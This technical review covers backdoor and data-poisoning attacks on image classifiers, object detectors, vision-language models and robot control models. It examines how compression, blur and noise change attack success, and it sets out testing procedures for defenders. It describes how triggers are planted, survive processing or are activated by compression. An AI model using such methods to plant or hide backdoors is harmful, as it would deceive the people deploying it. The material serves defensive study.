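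On unprocessed photographs, six of the triggers had an ASR of 98% to 100% on VGG16, one of the three networks. Earrings reached only 69%, because areas off the face had little effect on the network's output. The baseline without a trigger was 10%, as expected if one picture in ten already shows the target person.

Wenger and colleagues then processed the test photographs without changing the models. They blurred them with kernels of size 1 to 40, added Gaussian noise with a σ of 1 to 60, and applied progressive JPEG at levels from 1 to 39. On their JPEG scale, a higher number means more compression, the reverse of the usual quality factor.

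They plotted model accuracy and ASR as curves but gave no table of values. The two largest objects, the sunglasses and the bandana, kept a high ASR even where the distortion visibly lowered accuracy on clean faces. For some of the smaller triggers, ASR and accuracy declined together, so the processing did not disable those triggers without also harming accuracy.

That pattern makes sense, since blur and compression barely obscure a pair of sunglasses. The training photographs may also have helped. They showed each object in different light and at different angles, and the training code flipped, rotated and shifted them. The model therefore learned to recognize each object in a range of appearances, whereas a digital trigger usually has only one.

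A trial with video was closer to how images reach a model in practice. Wenger and colleagues used an iPhone 11 to film participants wearing the bandana in settings absent from the training data, then extracted still images of their faces. The attack success rate on those stills was 95%.

This tolerance has a drawback for the attacker, because similar objects can also activate the backdoor. When the volunteers wore 26 other accessories, such as hats, scarves and headbands, more than half of the accessories activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. Tests of a physical trigger should therefore include look-alike objects among the clean images.

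Results also varied considerably between models. Wenger and colleagues trained one model for each of the ten possible target people. With white tape as the trigger and a DenseNet network, ASR averaged 81% with a standard deviation of 8 points. A tester who trained only one model could easily mistake a difference of that size for an effect of compression.

Pasquini and Böhme ran a narrower test, in which they altered the trigger before inserting it and left the rest of the photograph unchanged. Their trigger, a partly transparent square, had a success rate of about 89% against a face-recognition model on their main set of photographs. The test shows how closely the trigger must match the original to work, but it does not simulate a website or camera, which would alter the whole picture.

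Moving the trigger and covering parts of it lowered its success rate the most, and shrinking it lowered the rate much more than enlarging it did. Changing its sharpness had almost no effect. The success rate stayed at 50% or higher under every alteration too slight to see.

Pasquini and Böhme tested JPEG compression of the whole image by running every experiment with and without a final save at quality 75. Compression lowered the success rate of the unaltered trigger by 0.68 percentage points, and the largest drop for any altered version was under 2 points. Saving at quality 75 therefore made almost no difference for a large visible trigger, although the trigger often failed when it was misplaced or partly hidden.

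When Pasquini and Böhme shifted the trigger across the picture, its success rate had small peaks at multiples of 8 pixels. They thought JPEG compression might explain these, since it uses an 8 by 8 pixel grid. But skipping the final JPEG save changed the results for shifted triggers by less than 2 points, so the cause may lie elsewhere. Networks of this type repeatedly halve the resolution of their internal maps, which could also favour shifts of 8 pixels.

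### Object detectors

A classifier gives each image one label, so a successful attack is easy to define. Newer backdoor tests use models with more complicated outputs, and the definition of attack success rate (ASR) varies with the type of output.

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, studied two attacks on object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find and label it. In one attack, the detector gives the attacker's chosen label to an object with a small blue square (the trigger) on it. In the other, the detector doesn't report the object. The attacker controls training and adds a penalty whenever the model confidently gives an object with the trigger its true label.

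For the mislabelling attack, ASR@50 is the share of triggered objects for which the detector produces a box with the target label that overlaps the object's own box by at least 50%, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A detector can also draw a second box on the same object and label it correctly, so Dunnett and colleagues also measured the true detection rate, TDR@50, which is the share of triggered objects that the detector still finds under their true label. An older attack, BadDet, shows why this is necessary. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, its ASR@50 was 99.45% with a detector called FCOS, yet FCOS also found 75.94% of the triggered objects under their true label.

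Dunnett and colleagues then tested FCOS and another detector, DINO, on images compressed at a range of JPEG qualities. Before compression, the mislabelling attack with digitally added triggers had an ASR@50 between 90% and 99% on these two detectors, and a TDR@50 of at most 17%. At quality 25, which they considered the best setting for a defender, ASR@50 was still above 60% and TDR@50 was below 45%.

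Compression noticeably weakened the attack but did not stop it. Any setting that substantially reduced ASR@50 also seriously reduced the detector's mean average precision, a standard measure of how well it finds and labels clean objects.

The disappearance attack's ASR also fell little under compression, but it is harder to interpret here. An attack counts as successful when the detector misses the object, and poor image quality causes misses even without a trigger. The control should be the detector's miss rate on the same objects without the trigger, at the same image quality. Mean average precision can indicate this problem, but it also reflects badly placed boxes and wrong labels, so a tester cannot just subtract it from ASR.

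### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and usually some text, and writes a caption or an answer. In *FreqDoor*, Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026) planted backdoors in three such models: BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and LLaVA. Their trigger mixes part of the frequency content of another picture into the image. It changes the strength of selected waves but not their positions, so the scene keeps its layout. An attack succeeds if the attacker's text appears in the model's output.

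The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for captions on COCO and Flickr8k, a smaller set of photographs. Prodhan and colleagues do not state the JPEG quality.

| Model | Pictures | ASR, unprocessed | After JPEG | After Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Flickr8k | 99.6% | 64.0% | 61.5% |
| BLIP-2 | COCO | 89.3% | 55.9% | 57.6% |
| InstructBLIP | Flickr8k | 99.8% | 64.0% | 75.9% |
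| InstructBLIP | COCO | 83.6% | 59.1% | 75.4% |
| LLaVA | Flickr8k | 98.4% | 53.2% | 8.5% |
| LLaVA | COCO | 54.5% | 51.6% | 9.8% |

After JPEG compression, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 52% and 64% in every case. The models differed far more after blurring, when at least three quarters of the attacks on InstructBLIP still worked but nearly all of those on LLaVA failed, even though the trigger was of the same kind. Robustness to processing therefore depends on the model as well as the trigger.

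Testing the trigger's coarse, medium and fine waves separately helps explain why it survived JPEG. When Prodhan and colleagues applied only the coarse waves, ASR was between 50% and 56% on the three models, compared with 4% or less for only the medium or fine waves. The models therefore rely mainly on coarse patterns, which JPEG tends to preserve. Blur also removes mostly fine detail, so it is puzzling that the trigger failed on LLaVA under blur, and the paper does not explain why.

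A backdoored model can write the attacker's phrase without the trigger, even though a clean model would almost never do so by chance. In their comparison with older attacks, Prodhan and colleagues report ASRs of 32.8% and 69.4% on clean COCO pictures for two backdoored versions of BLIP-2. Testers of these models therefore still need to run processed clean pictures through the backdoored model.

### Robot control models

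Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes INFUSE, an attack that puts a backdoor into such a model before its release. The backdoor is designed to survive when users train the model further on their own clean data. The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a blue mug, and the robot fails at its task when the object is in view.

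Zhou and colleagues tested both JPEG and noise, and published the robot's success rate without the trigger beside each ASR.

| Processing | ASR | Task success, no trigger |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality 100, or noise level 0 | 95.3% | 95.0% |
| JPEG quality 80 | 93.3% | 92.0% |
| JPEG quality 60 | 92.3% | 91.8% |
| JPEG quality 40 | 89.4% | 91.5% |
| JPEG quality 20 | 87.5% | 90.8% |
| Noise level 0.02 | 95.0% | 92.0% |
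| Noise level 0.04 | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| Noise level 0.06 | 93.2% | 91.7% |
| Noise level 0.08 | 91.5% | 91.5% |

The attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 87% throughout. A mug, like the sunglasses, is a whole object with a distinctive shape and colour, so it stays visible under moderate noise and JPEG compression at quality 20.

These percentages are not shares of triggered images, however. Zhou and colleagues calculate ASR from four task success rates:

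ASR = (1 − *b*₁/*n*₁) × (*b*₀/*n*₀), with a maximum of 1

Here *b* is the backdoored model's success rate and *n* is a normal model's. The subscript 1 means the trigger is present, and 0 means it is absent. The first factor rises as the trigger makes the robot fail more often. The second factor falls if the backdoored model also performs badly without the trigger.

ASR can therefore drop under compression even if the trigger works as well as before. At quality 20, the backdoored robot succeeded 90.8% of the time without the mug, compared with 96.4% for a normal model on uncompressed images, so the second factor is 0.94. If the formula uses the normal model's success rates on uncompressed images, an ASR of 87.5% means that the robot succeeded about 7% of the time with the mug in view, up from 3% before compression. By this calculation, about half of the 7.8-point fall in ASR comes from the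 robot's poorer performance without the mug and half from a weaker trigger.

### One number in place of a curve

Papers on backdoors usually summarise robustness in one sentence of the abstract, which can leave out important results. Xue and colleagues say in their abstract that the ASR of the "common backdoor attack" falls below 10% after compression. That figure is for the noise trigger on CIFAR-10. The logo trigger, which is equally common, still had an ASR of about 86% on the same images.

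The abstract of *FreqDoor* states that the attack "remains effective under common image preprocessing". This is fair for InstructBLIP under blur but not for LLaVA, where the attack success rate fell from 98.4% to 8.5%.

Ratios can also mislead. Prodhan and colleagues define retention as ASR after processing divided by ASR before it. LLaVA on COCO has the highest retention under JPEG, 0.947, but also the lowest ASR after JPEG, 51.6%. Its retention is high because its ASR was only 54.5% before compression.

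Reporting only whether the ASR passes a threshold loses even more information. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (Hou, Hua et al., 2022) compares several attacks in a table and calls an attack's robustness to an operation "strong" if its ASR on CIFAR-10 exceeds 50%. An attack with an ASR of 51% would get the same label as one with 99%. The optimised patch whose ASR fell by almost half under JPEG, to 54.73%, would also count as strong.

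Even an accurate ASR at one setting is a poor guide to the ASR at the next, because a trigger can fail abruptly. On flat grey, a one-pixel checkerboard of 4 grey levels survives JPEG at quality 75 but vanishes at quality 50. The drop is more gradual on real pictures, but locating it still requires measurements on both sides.

A reader judging such a claim should therefore look for these things in the body of the paper:

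- ASR and clean accuracy at every setting, including no processing, with separate results for each trigger and model
- the codec, its settings and the order of operations, in enough detail to repeat the test
- how often the backdoored model gives the target answer to processed clean images, and how often a clean model gives it to processed triggered ones
- the exact definition of success, including whether images of the target class count
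- the number of test images and of separately trained models
- whether the attacker trained the model on processed triggers

Few papers supply all of this. Of the papers described here that test ordinary compression or noise, only the one by Zhou and colleagues gives numerical values for both attack and clean performance at each of several strengths.

A full curve lets a reader find the ASR across the range of settings a particular system uses. If a website saves pictures at qualities between 70 and 85, an operator worried about attacks should use the highest ASR in that range, while someone claiming that a trigger reliably survives the website should use the lowest.

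## Poisoned training images that are compressed before use

The previous tests used models that had learned their trigger from unprocessed images. If someone compresses a poisoned dataset before training, the model learns from images in which compression may have weakened, changed or removed the trigger.

### What a model can learn from compressed poison

At JPEG quality 50, a one-pixel checkerboard of 4 grey levels on flat grey vanishes. The poisoned picture becomes an ordinary picture with the wrong label, so the model cannot learn a trigger from it. A checkerboard of 8 grey levels becomes stronger and distorted, but a new model can still learn it because the distortion is the same in every poisoned picture.

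In real photographs, the part of the trigger that survives compression varies from picture to picture. A model can still learn a weak pattern if it recurs across thousands of poisoned pictures. If what survives looks like random error, there is no common pattern to learn.

*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) gives an example of the second case, with poisons aimed at textual inversion, which teaches an image generator a new concept from a few pictures. Before compression, the poison's pixel changes clustered around two values. After JPEG compression at quality 25, they had a single bell-shaped spread, much like random noise.

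Compression weakens some poisons more than others. "Unlearnable examples" are pictures that their owners alter so that models trained on them perform badly. In *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026), compressing such pictures before training raised the models' accuracy by 38% on average, which largely undid the protection. The protective poison for vision-language models in *DP^2-VL* (2026), which was optimised with JPEG in mind, held up better and kept part of its effect after JPEG compression at quality 50 or 75. Neither poison is a backdoor, but both, like a backdoor planted in training images, depend on what the model can still learn after compression.

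### Three triggers, six codecs and four classifiers

The earlier remark that WaNet withstands compression better than FTrojan and BppAttack is based on an experiment in *Inevitable Encounters* (Li, Chen and Chen, 2026). They used CIFAR-10, GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign) and CelebA (celebrity faces). They sorted the faces into eight classes by combining three yes-or-no attributes: heavy makeup, an open mouth and a smile.

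Li and colleagues resized every image to 64 by 64 pixels, added triggers to some, compressed them all, and trained classifiers on the decompressed images. They compressed the test images in the same way. The codecs were JPEG, JPEG2000, BPG (a format derived from video compression) and three learned codecs. The poisoning rates followed the original attacks, which used 5% for FTrojan, 10% for WaNet and 20% for BppAttack.

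The table shows results for one learned codec, Mbt-2018. Each cell gives ASR first and clean accuracy second.

| Classifier | Pictures | Accuracy without poison | FTrojan | BppAttack | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 93.57% | 12.53% / 92.21% | 44.17% / 88.03% | 77.58% / 84.72% |
| ResNet-18 | GTSRB | 99.22% | 30.61% / 95.72% | 42.25% / 90.78% | 72.32% / 94.43% |
| ResNet-18 | CelebA | 76.90% | 31.16% / 75.25% | 32.73% / 74.69% | 79.00% / 76.49% |
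| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | 92.58% | 10.71% / 91.86% | 13.07% / 90.95% | 16.74% / 90.35% |
| MobileNetV2 | GTSRB | 98.78% | 16.09% / 96.83% | 22.75% / 95.97% | 60.75% / 94.13% |
| MobileNetV2 | CelebA | 77.35% | 29.35% / 77.50% | 31.91% / 77.51% | 77.43% / 75.63% |

WaNet did best in every row, which is consistent with a warp surviving compression better than a faint texture or a reduced palette. The poisoning rates do not explain its lead, since BppAttack poisoned twice as many images and still did worse.

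WaNet's ASR depended heavily on the classifier. On CIFAR-10, it was 77.58% with ResNet-18, 51.25% with a variant of ResNet-18, 28.05% with SENet, and only 16.74% with MobileNetV2, a smaller network designed for phones. WaNet reached 60.75% on GTSRB and 77.43% on CelebA with MobileNetV2, so that network can learn the warp. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference.

By comparison, the choice of codec made little difference. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ASR across all six codecs stayed between 73% and 78% for WaNet, 10% and 14% for FTrojan, and 43% and 49% for BppAttack. These results apply only to the compression strengths that Li and colleagues chose. Their JPEG files for GTSRB averaged 1.92 bits per pixel, compared with 24 for uncompressed colour, and a milder setting could give quite different results.

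### How much of the ASR comes from the trigger

FTrojan's ASR on CelebA was between 27% and 32% with all four classifiers, and BppAttack's was between 31% and 33%. A common target class explains these rates more plausibly than surviving triggers do, because two such different triggers would be unlikely to have equally strong remaining effects in four networks. Smiling people often have their mouths open, so the eight attribute combinations are not equally frequent, and a model unaffected by the trigger will still put many faces in a common class.

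An experiment with all-to-all attacks also supports this explanation for FTrojan. In these attacks, the attacker wants each triggered image to get the label of the next class in the list, so one common class cannot inflate ASR. With ResNet-18, FTrojan's ASR was 1.13% on CIFAR-10 and 3.50% on CelebA, which suggests that almost none of the trigger was left to learn. On GTSRB it was 13.30%, so some of the trigger probably survived there.

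Clean accuracy also fell, probably because of wrong labels. BppAttack puts the target label on a fifth of the training pictures. If compression erases the trigger, nothing distinguishes those pictures from correctly labelled ones, so training on them can make the model less accurate even when no backdoor forms. On GTSRB with ResNet-18, BppAttack lowered accuracy from 99.22% to 90.78%. In tests without compression by Wang and colleagues, who designed BppAttack, accuracy on GTSRB fell by only 0.06 points.

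### The missing uncompressed comparison

Measuring the loss caused by compression requires the ASR of the same classifiers trained on uncompressed copies of the same pictures. Li and colleagues instead cite the ASRs of nearly 100% in the original attack papers. On CIFAR-10, the BppAttack paper by Wang and colleagues reports 99.91% for BppAttack and 99.55% for WaNet, and the FTrojan paper reports 99.97% for FTrojan. Those experiments used 32 by 32 pictures, and the one on FTrojan used a different network.

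The BppAttack paper assumes an attacker who controls the training, and warns that ordinary training has difficulty learning image changes as small as BppAttack's. If Li and colleagues trained in the ordinary way, part of BppAttack's drop may be unrelated to compression.

Li and colleagues also show that an attacker who controls the encoding can preserve a trigger through compression or induce a new one. With preserved triggers and the same poisoning rates, ResNet-18 reached an ASR between 94% and 99% on CIFAR-10 for all three attacks. The classifier could therefore learn these triggers, so compression is the most likely cause of most of the drop. This comparison is an imperfect control, though, because the special encoding produced an ASR of 41% to 48% on GTSRB even without the original trigger.

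They attribute the failures to the loss of high frequencies, because removing those frequencies from triggered test images made ASR fall sharply. That experiment shows what a model relies on after learning the complete trigger, but not that a new model would fail to learn the coarse part alone.

Wang and colleagues tested this more directly in an older experiment with FTrojan, where they smoothed all the images before training. On GTSRB, the mildest Gaussian filter, 3 by 3 pixels, reduced ASR from 99.25% to 8.45%, so removing fine detail largely stopped the model from learning this trigger. The filter also lowered clean accuracy, from 97.20% to 90.81% on GTSRB and from 87.12% to 69.72% on CIFAR-10. Some of that loss may have come from training on blurred images and testing on sharp ones.

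### Clean-label attacks

Clean-label attacks rely on small, finely detailed changes, so compression should damage them badly. Li and colleagues tested two such attacks, Sleeper Agent and Narcissus. Sleeper Agent slightly alters training pictures, without adding a patch, so that the trained model mislabels pictures that do carry one. Narcissus computes a faint trigger and adds it to pictures of the target class. After compression, the attack success rate was 10.04% for Sleeper Agent and 17.27% for Narcissus.

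Neither attack reliably reaches 100% success on uncompressed images, so 100% is the wrong baseline for these numbers. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) reports 49.1% for Sleeper Agent before any defence. In *Wicked Oddities* (2024), Narcissus with 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures had an ASR of 13.06%, 56.16% or 89.65%, depending on which pictures were poisoned. An ASR of 17.27% can therefore occur without any compression.

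The runs in which Li and colleagues preserved the poison are a better baseline for measuring the effect of compression. In those runs, Sleeper Agent reached a success rate of 45.24% and Narcissus 50.26%, so ordinary compression probably lowered each rate by about 35 percentage points.

### Compressing the pictures again

Dataset curators, who collect and check training data, usually receive files that others have already compressed, and can compress them again. Li and colleagues tested this on GTSRB with three triggers that had survived the first compression: a preserved FTrojan trigger, and a coarse and a fine version of a trigger that the encoding itself creates. The table gives ASR after a further JPEG step.

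| Trigger | Not recompressed | Quality 90 | Quality 75 | Quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan, preserved | 89.34% | 25.56% | 17.87% | 10.83% |
| Encoding trigger, coarse | 100.00% | 97.08% | 95.65% | 79.59% |
| Encoding trigger, fine | 100.00% | 96.57% | 88.87% | 73.27% |

Even compression at quality 90 greatly weakened FTrojan, whose attacker had prepared only for the first codec. No setting came close to disabling the encoding triggers. Quality 50 weakened them most, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 6.38 to 9.11 points across the three triggers. The fine version, which was harder for a matched frequency detector to detect, was also easier to weaken.

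Li and colleagues do not make clear whether they retrained the classifiers on recompressed images or recompressed only the test images. The large accuracy loss at quality 50 fits the second reading better, because classifiers trained on sharp images would then have been tested on degraded ones. If so, the results apply to compressing the inputs of an already trained model, and a curator who recompresses images before training could get different results.

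They clearly did retrain in a related test that blurred all the training images with a Gaussian filter. With a 7 by 7 filter, ASR was still 96.21% for the coarse encoding trigger and 80.73% for the fine one. They do not report how the blurring affected clean accuracy.

Using clean data from elsewhere may not help either. Li and colleagues replaced half or all of the clean training images with uncompressed ones, keeping the dataset the same size. ASR changed by less than one point for the preserved FTrojan trigger and not at all for the encoding trigger.

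A learned network can replace the second codec. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) describes a defence against poisoned data that rebuilds each image from a limited set of learned codes, and reports poison success of at most 1.64% with clean accuracy of 91–95%.

### A procedure for dataset curators

To find out whether recompression protects a dataset, a curator has to measure ASR, which requires a known trigger. The curator rarely knows which trigger an attacker may have used, so it is practical to plant test triggers in a copy of the data. A visible patch, a warp and a faint texture would cover quite different cases, and any trigger the curator suspects should also be included.

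1. Start from data that is as trustworthy as possible, and make a clean copy and a poisoned copy. Record the trigger, the poisoning rate and which pictures carry it.
2. Recompress every picture in both copies with the same encoder and settings. Keep the versions from before recompression, which makes four training sets. Treating only some sources or classes would leave compression traces that differ between them, and a model can learn such traces as a trigger.
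3. Train the same classifier from scratch on each of the four sets, with several random seeds.
4. Measure ASR on test pictures outside the target class, once with the recompression and once without it. Count how often each model gives the target label to the same pictures without the trigger.
5. Measure clean accuracy on pictures processed as they will be in use.
6. Repeat with other quality settings, a second codec and a second classifier. Li and colleagues found that a trigger adapted to one learned codec could fail under another, so a result from a single codec may be misleading.

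With one trigger, one quality setting per codec, two classifiers and three seeds, this takes 36 training runs, which is practical for small networks and small images but not for a large model. A curator can use a smaller classifier as a stand-in, but this can mislead. In WaNet's results on CIFAR-10, a curator who tested only MobileNetV2 would have concluded that compression stopped the attack, while a ResNet-18 trained on the same data would have learned the backdoor.

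Interpreting the result requires a comparison with a model trained on the same poisoned set without recompression. Suppose ASR is 97% for that model and 3% for the one trained on the recompressed set, and 2% of pictures without a trigger also get the target label. Recompression has then almost certainly prevented the backdoor. If ASR was only 20% without recompression, a fall to 3% is weak evidence of recompression's effect, because the attack barely worked to begin with. Repeated runs are also needed to interpret ASR. In *Incompatibility Clustering*, Sleeper Agent's ASR under the proposed defence was 14.1% ± 15.6 percentage points.

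Testing with and without recompression at step 4 also helps avoid underestimating the backdoor. A model that has learned a faint remainder of the trigger may respond weakly to recompressed test images but strongly to an intact trigger, which an attacker may send to the deployed model.

With these controls, a low ASR shows only that one classifier, trained on data processed in one way, did not learn one trigger. The original files still contain the poison, and anyone who trains on them directly may get a working backdoor. Wrong labels also remain after recompression, so a curator should compare the accuracy of models trained on the clean and poisoned copies even when ASR is close to zero. The result does not apply to a model that someone else has already trained, because that model may have learned the trigger before any compression.

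## Backdoors that compression or noise can switch on

Compression can itself be the trigger, whereas most of the triggers described so far are patterns that an attacker adds to a picture. Saving an ordinary photograph as a JPEG is then enough to produce the attacker's chosen output, even if the sender has no malicious intent.

### A model that misbehaves on JPEGs

Duan, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Backdoor Attack via JPEG Compression*, built classifiers that label pictures correctly until someone compresses them, and then give nearly all of them one target label. In their illustration, the classifier labels a stop sign "left turn" after compression. The attacker must control training and supply the finished model.

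JPEG's rounding leaves traces that a network can learn, such as missing fine detail and small jumps at the edges of the 8 by 8 blocks. During training, the attacker applies JPEG-like compression whose quantisation tables change along with the model. The model therefore seems to learn what many versions of the rounding have in common.

| Pictures | Accuracy, normal model | Clean accuracy, backdoored model | ASR on the attacker's compressed pictures |
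|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.67% | 99.40% | 99.95% |
| GTSRB | 99.52% | 99.48% | 99.98% |
| CelebA, eight classes | 79.14% | 78.60% | 100.00% |

Duan and colleagues compressed clean test pictures with standard JPEG. The attack success rate was above 97.5% at quality 90 and above 99% at every lower quality they tested, down to 10. The slightly lower rate at quality 90 makes sense because JPEG uses smaller quantisation steps at higher quality, which leave fainter traces.

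When the researchers fixed the tables at the standard values for quality 90 instead of letting them change, ASR on the attacker's own GTSRB pictures was still 99.99%, but the model responded much less reliably to ordinary JPEGs.

As a control, they processed clean pictures with JPEG2000, colour quantisation and Gaussian noise. The model assigned the target label to 9.84% of the MNIST pictures, 0.55% of GTSRB and 28.08% of CelebA. These are probably the shares of pictures that belong to the target class, since a model this accurate on MNIST is unlikely to mistake a tenth of the other digits for the target. On each dataset, the three kinds of processing gave identical rates, so they may have been too mild to change many predictions. The control still shows that the backdoor does not respond to every slight loss of quality.

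CelebA's files are already JPEGs, so even the "uncompressed" faces had been compressed once without activating the backdoor. Researchers normally shrink these faces before training, which probably removes most traces of that compression. A system that compresses pictures before shrinking them might therefore leave such a backdoor inactive, while one that shrinks them before compressing would activate it.

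A backdoor of this kind may respond to only some JPEGs, depending on how it is trained. With other training settings on GTSRB, ASR averaged over JPEG qualities 10 to 90 ranged from 23.53% to 99.67%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 99.3%.

### Compression traces as the poison

An attacker who can only contribute training data can use compression in a simpler way. In *Everyone Can Attack*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) saved a small share of the training images as JPEG or WebP files, changed their labels and left the other images unchanged. Only the compression traces reliably predicted the new labels, so the model learned those traces as a trigger.

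The table shows results with 5% of the training pictures poisoned. "Next class" refers to an all-to-all attack. The last two columns show results for attacks with a single target class when the test pictures were in a different format from the poisoned training pictures.

| Pictures | Clean accuracy | ASR, one target | ASR, next class | JPEG poison, WebP test | WebP poison, JPEG test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
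| MNIST | 98% | 99% | 95% | 43% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 100% | 87% | 41% | 92% |
| GTSRB | 97% | 100% | 91% | 97% | 100% |
| CelebA | 80% | 100% | 76% | 42% | 86% |

The all-to-all attack is harder because the model must identify an image's true class before it can output the next class. On CelebA, the model classifies only 80% of clean faces correctly, so an ASR of 76% is close to the expected maximum.

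Poisoning 1% of the pictures gave a single-target ASR of 88% on MNIST and at least 99% on the other datasets. On CIFAR-10, about 50 poisoned pictures were enough for an ASR near 100% at JPEG quality 30. ASR was lower at higher qualities, as expected given the fainter traces. The attack also worked when the poisoned pictures had correct labels. Compressing a tenth of the pictures in CIFAR-10's target class at quality 30 again brought ASR close to 100%.

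Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two formats to the size of the traces they leave. WebP's traces are smaller and harder to learn, but a model that has learned them also responds to JPEG's stronger traces.

### When every picture goes through the same codec

This data poisoning depends on a contrast between compressed and uncompressed pictures. Li and colleagues removed that contrast by compressing both the clean and the poisoned training pictures. The attack by Yang and colleagues then had an attack success rate of 23.20% on CIFAR-10 and 30.84% on CelebA. For a version of the attack by Duan and colleagues, the rates were 27.10% on CIFAR-10 and 28.62% on CelebA.

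Any remaining effect on CelebA is probably small, because the figures are close to the 28.08% that Duan and colleagues measured with processing that did not activate their backdoor, although the two teams may have chosen different target classes. On CIFAR-10, where each class has a tenth of the pictures, some of the trigger may have survived, or the wrong labels may have made the models favour the target class in general.

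Li and colleagues caution that these numbers do not describe either attack under its original protocol. In the original version of one attack, Yang and colleagues left the clean pictures uncompressed. For the other, Li and colleagues applied a fixed JPEG step to the data instead of training the compression and the model together, which Duan and colleagues had found very important.

The result therefore helps someone preparing a dataset, but it does not show that a finished model from an untrusted supplier is safe. If the model contains Duan and colleagues' backdoor, compressing every input would activate the backdoor on nearly all of them. An owner who tests the model on lossless files and then uses it on JPEGs would discover this only after deployment.

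### Deferred backdoors and corrupted training pictures

*Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (Shin and Park, 2024) describes deferred backdoors, in which noise and compression play a less direct part. The attacker plants an ordinary backdoor and then suppresses it, so that the model answers correctly even when the trigger is present. The backdoor returns when the user fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on clean pictures.

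In one case, Shin and Park used VGG16, a standard image classifier, with CIFAR-10 and the hidden-text trigger SSBA. The attack success rate (ASR) was 99.69% after they planted the backdoor, 0.60% after they suppressed it and 48.54% after they fine-tuned the suppressed model on ordinary pictures. When they fine-tuned the suppressed model on deliberately corrupted pictures and tested it on corrupted pictures, the highest ASR was 99.76%.

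The paper gives that figure for Gaussian noise in its text, but its table lists it under fog at the highest severity. The table's noise results for this model are the same as those for ResNet-18, which looks like a copying error, so the effect of noise on this model is unclear. JPEG compression had a similar effect to fog, with ASRs of 98% to 99% at all three severities.

Fine-tuning brought the backdoor back, and did so more completely with corrupted pictures. Before fine-tuning, the same suppressed model had an ASR of at most 1.62% on triggered pictures with fog or JPEG compression, so the rise from 48.54% to 99.76% does not mean that adding fog or noise to an input activated a dormant backdoor. Because both the fine-tuning pictures and the test pictures changed, the comparison cannot separate their effects. A general bias towards the target class cannot explain the 99.76%, because the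 model still labelled 73.79% of the foggy pictures without a trigger correctly.

Corruption did not always help the attacker. The table gives ASR after fine-tuning, with each corruption at its highest severity. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Pictures, model and trigger | Ordinary pictures | JPEG | Gaussian noise | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16, SSBA | 48.54% | 98.95% | unclear | 99.76% |
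| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, BadNets | 94.07% | 76.67% | 64.47% | 79.65% |
| CIFAR-10, EfficientNet-B0, BadNets | 86.13% | 42.36% | 31.46% | 30.21% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18, BadNets | 32.70% | 96.37% | 84.23% | 56.66% |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG16, BadNets | 27.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Some of Shin and Park's results could reflect direct activation. Before fine-tuning, the suppressed BadNets backdoor in ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet had an ASR of 0.46% on ordinary pictures, about 7% to 8% on JPEGs and 21.01% in the heaviest fog. Corruption may therefore partly undo the suppression. But the model's accuracy in that fog was only 7.06%, so it may have been defaulting to the target label, and there are no results for foggy pictures without the trigger to rule this out.

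### Checking clean pictures for a shift towards one class

Two common detection methods missed both attacks that use compression as a trigger. Neural Cleanse, a form of trigger inversion, did not flag the models, and STRIP did not flag the compressed pictures. Yang and colleagues suggest that STRIP destroys the compression traces when it overlays other pictures on the input.

A more direct test compares the model's predictions on clean pictures before and after processing. The tester should start with the least processed pictures available, because a backdoor that responds to JPEG may already be active on a test set of JPEGs. For each true class, the tester then counts how many pictures get each label before and after processing. Anyone who has measured ASR with processed clean copies as a control already has the predictions for the processed pictures.

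A test for these backdoors needs to measure more than overall accuracy. Suppose two models classify the ten kinds of traffic sign from the earlier example, and a tester runs both on the 900 pictures that do not show speed limits. The models give the same results on the unprocessed pictures, and compression lowers the accuracy of both from 94% to 70%.

| Model's answer | Either model, unprocessed | Model A, compressed | Model B, compressed |
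|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 846 | 630 | 630 |
| Wrong, "speed limit" | 6 | 33 | 222 |
| Wrong, any other label | 48 | 237 | 48 |

Each model makes 216 more mistakes after compression. Model A's 270 mistakes are spread across the wrong labels. Each picture has nine possible wrong labels, so an even spread would put 30 mistakes under "speed limit", and the actual count of 33 is well within chance. In model B, the whole increase is under "speed limit", which strongly suggests that compression activates something in the model.

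The counts for each true class help to rule out ordinary blurring as the cause of the errors. Blurring makes similar signs harder to tell apart, so a model might classify other round signs with red borders as speed limits, but it is much less likely to do so with triangular warning signs. If pictures from all nine classes are misclassified as "speed limit" at similar rates, a backdoor is the more likely cause.

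Heavy distortion can also push a normal model towards one label, so the tester should run the same pictures through a clean model of the same design and compare the two at several distortion strengths. A large shift at quality 90, where the clean model loses almost no accuracy, is much stronger evidence of a backdoor than the same shift at quality 10. The tester should also try every format the system accepts, because a backdoor that JPEG switches on may stay off under JPEG2000 or switch on only partly under WebP.

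Total counts per predicted label can hide an all-to-all backdoor. If compression causes the model to assign 90 of the 100 pictures in every class to the next class, each label still gets about 100 pictures. But accuracy drops sharply, and separate counts for each true class show that nearly all the pictures in a class get the same wrong label.

Poisoned training data can also cause a sharp fall in accuracy without a shift towards any class. *Deferred Poisoning* (2024) describes an attack that leaves a model accurate on clean pictures but unusually sensitive to natural noise. The attack has no target label to find, so the warning sign is a much larger loss of accuracy than a clean model shows under the same mild processing.

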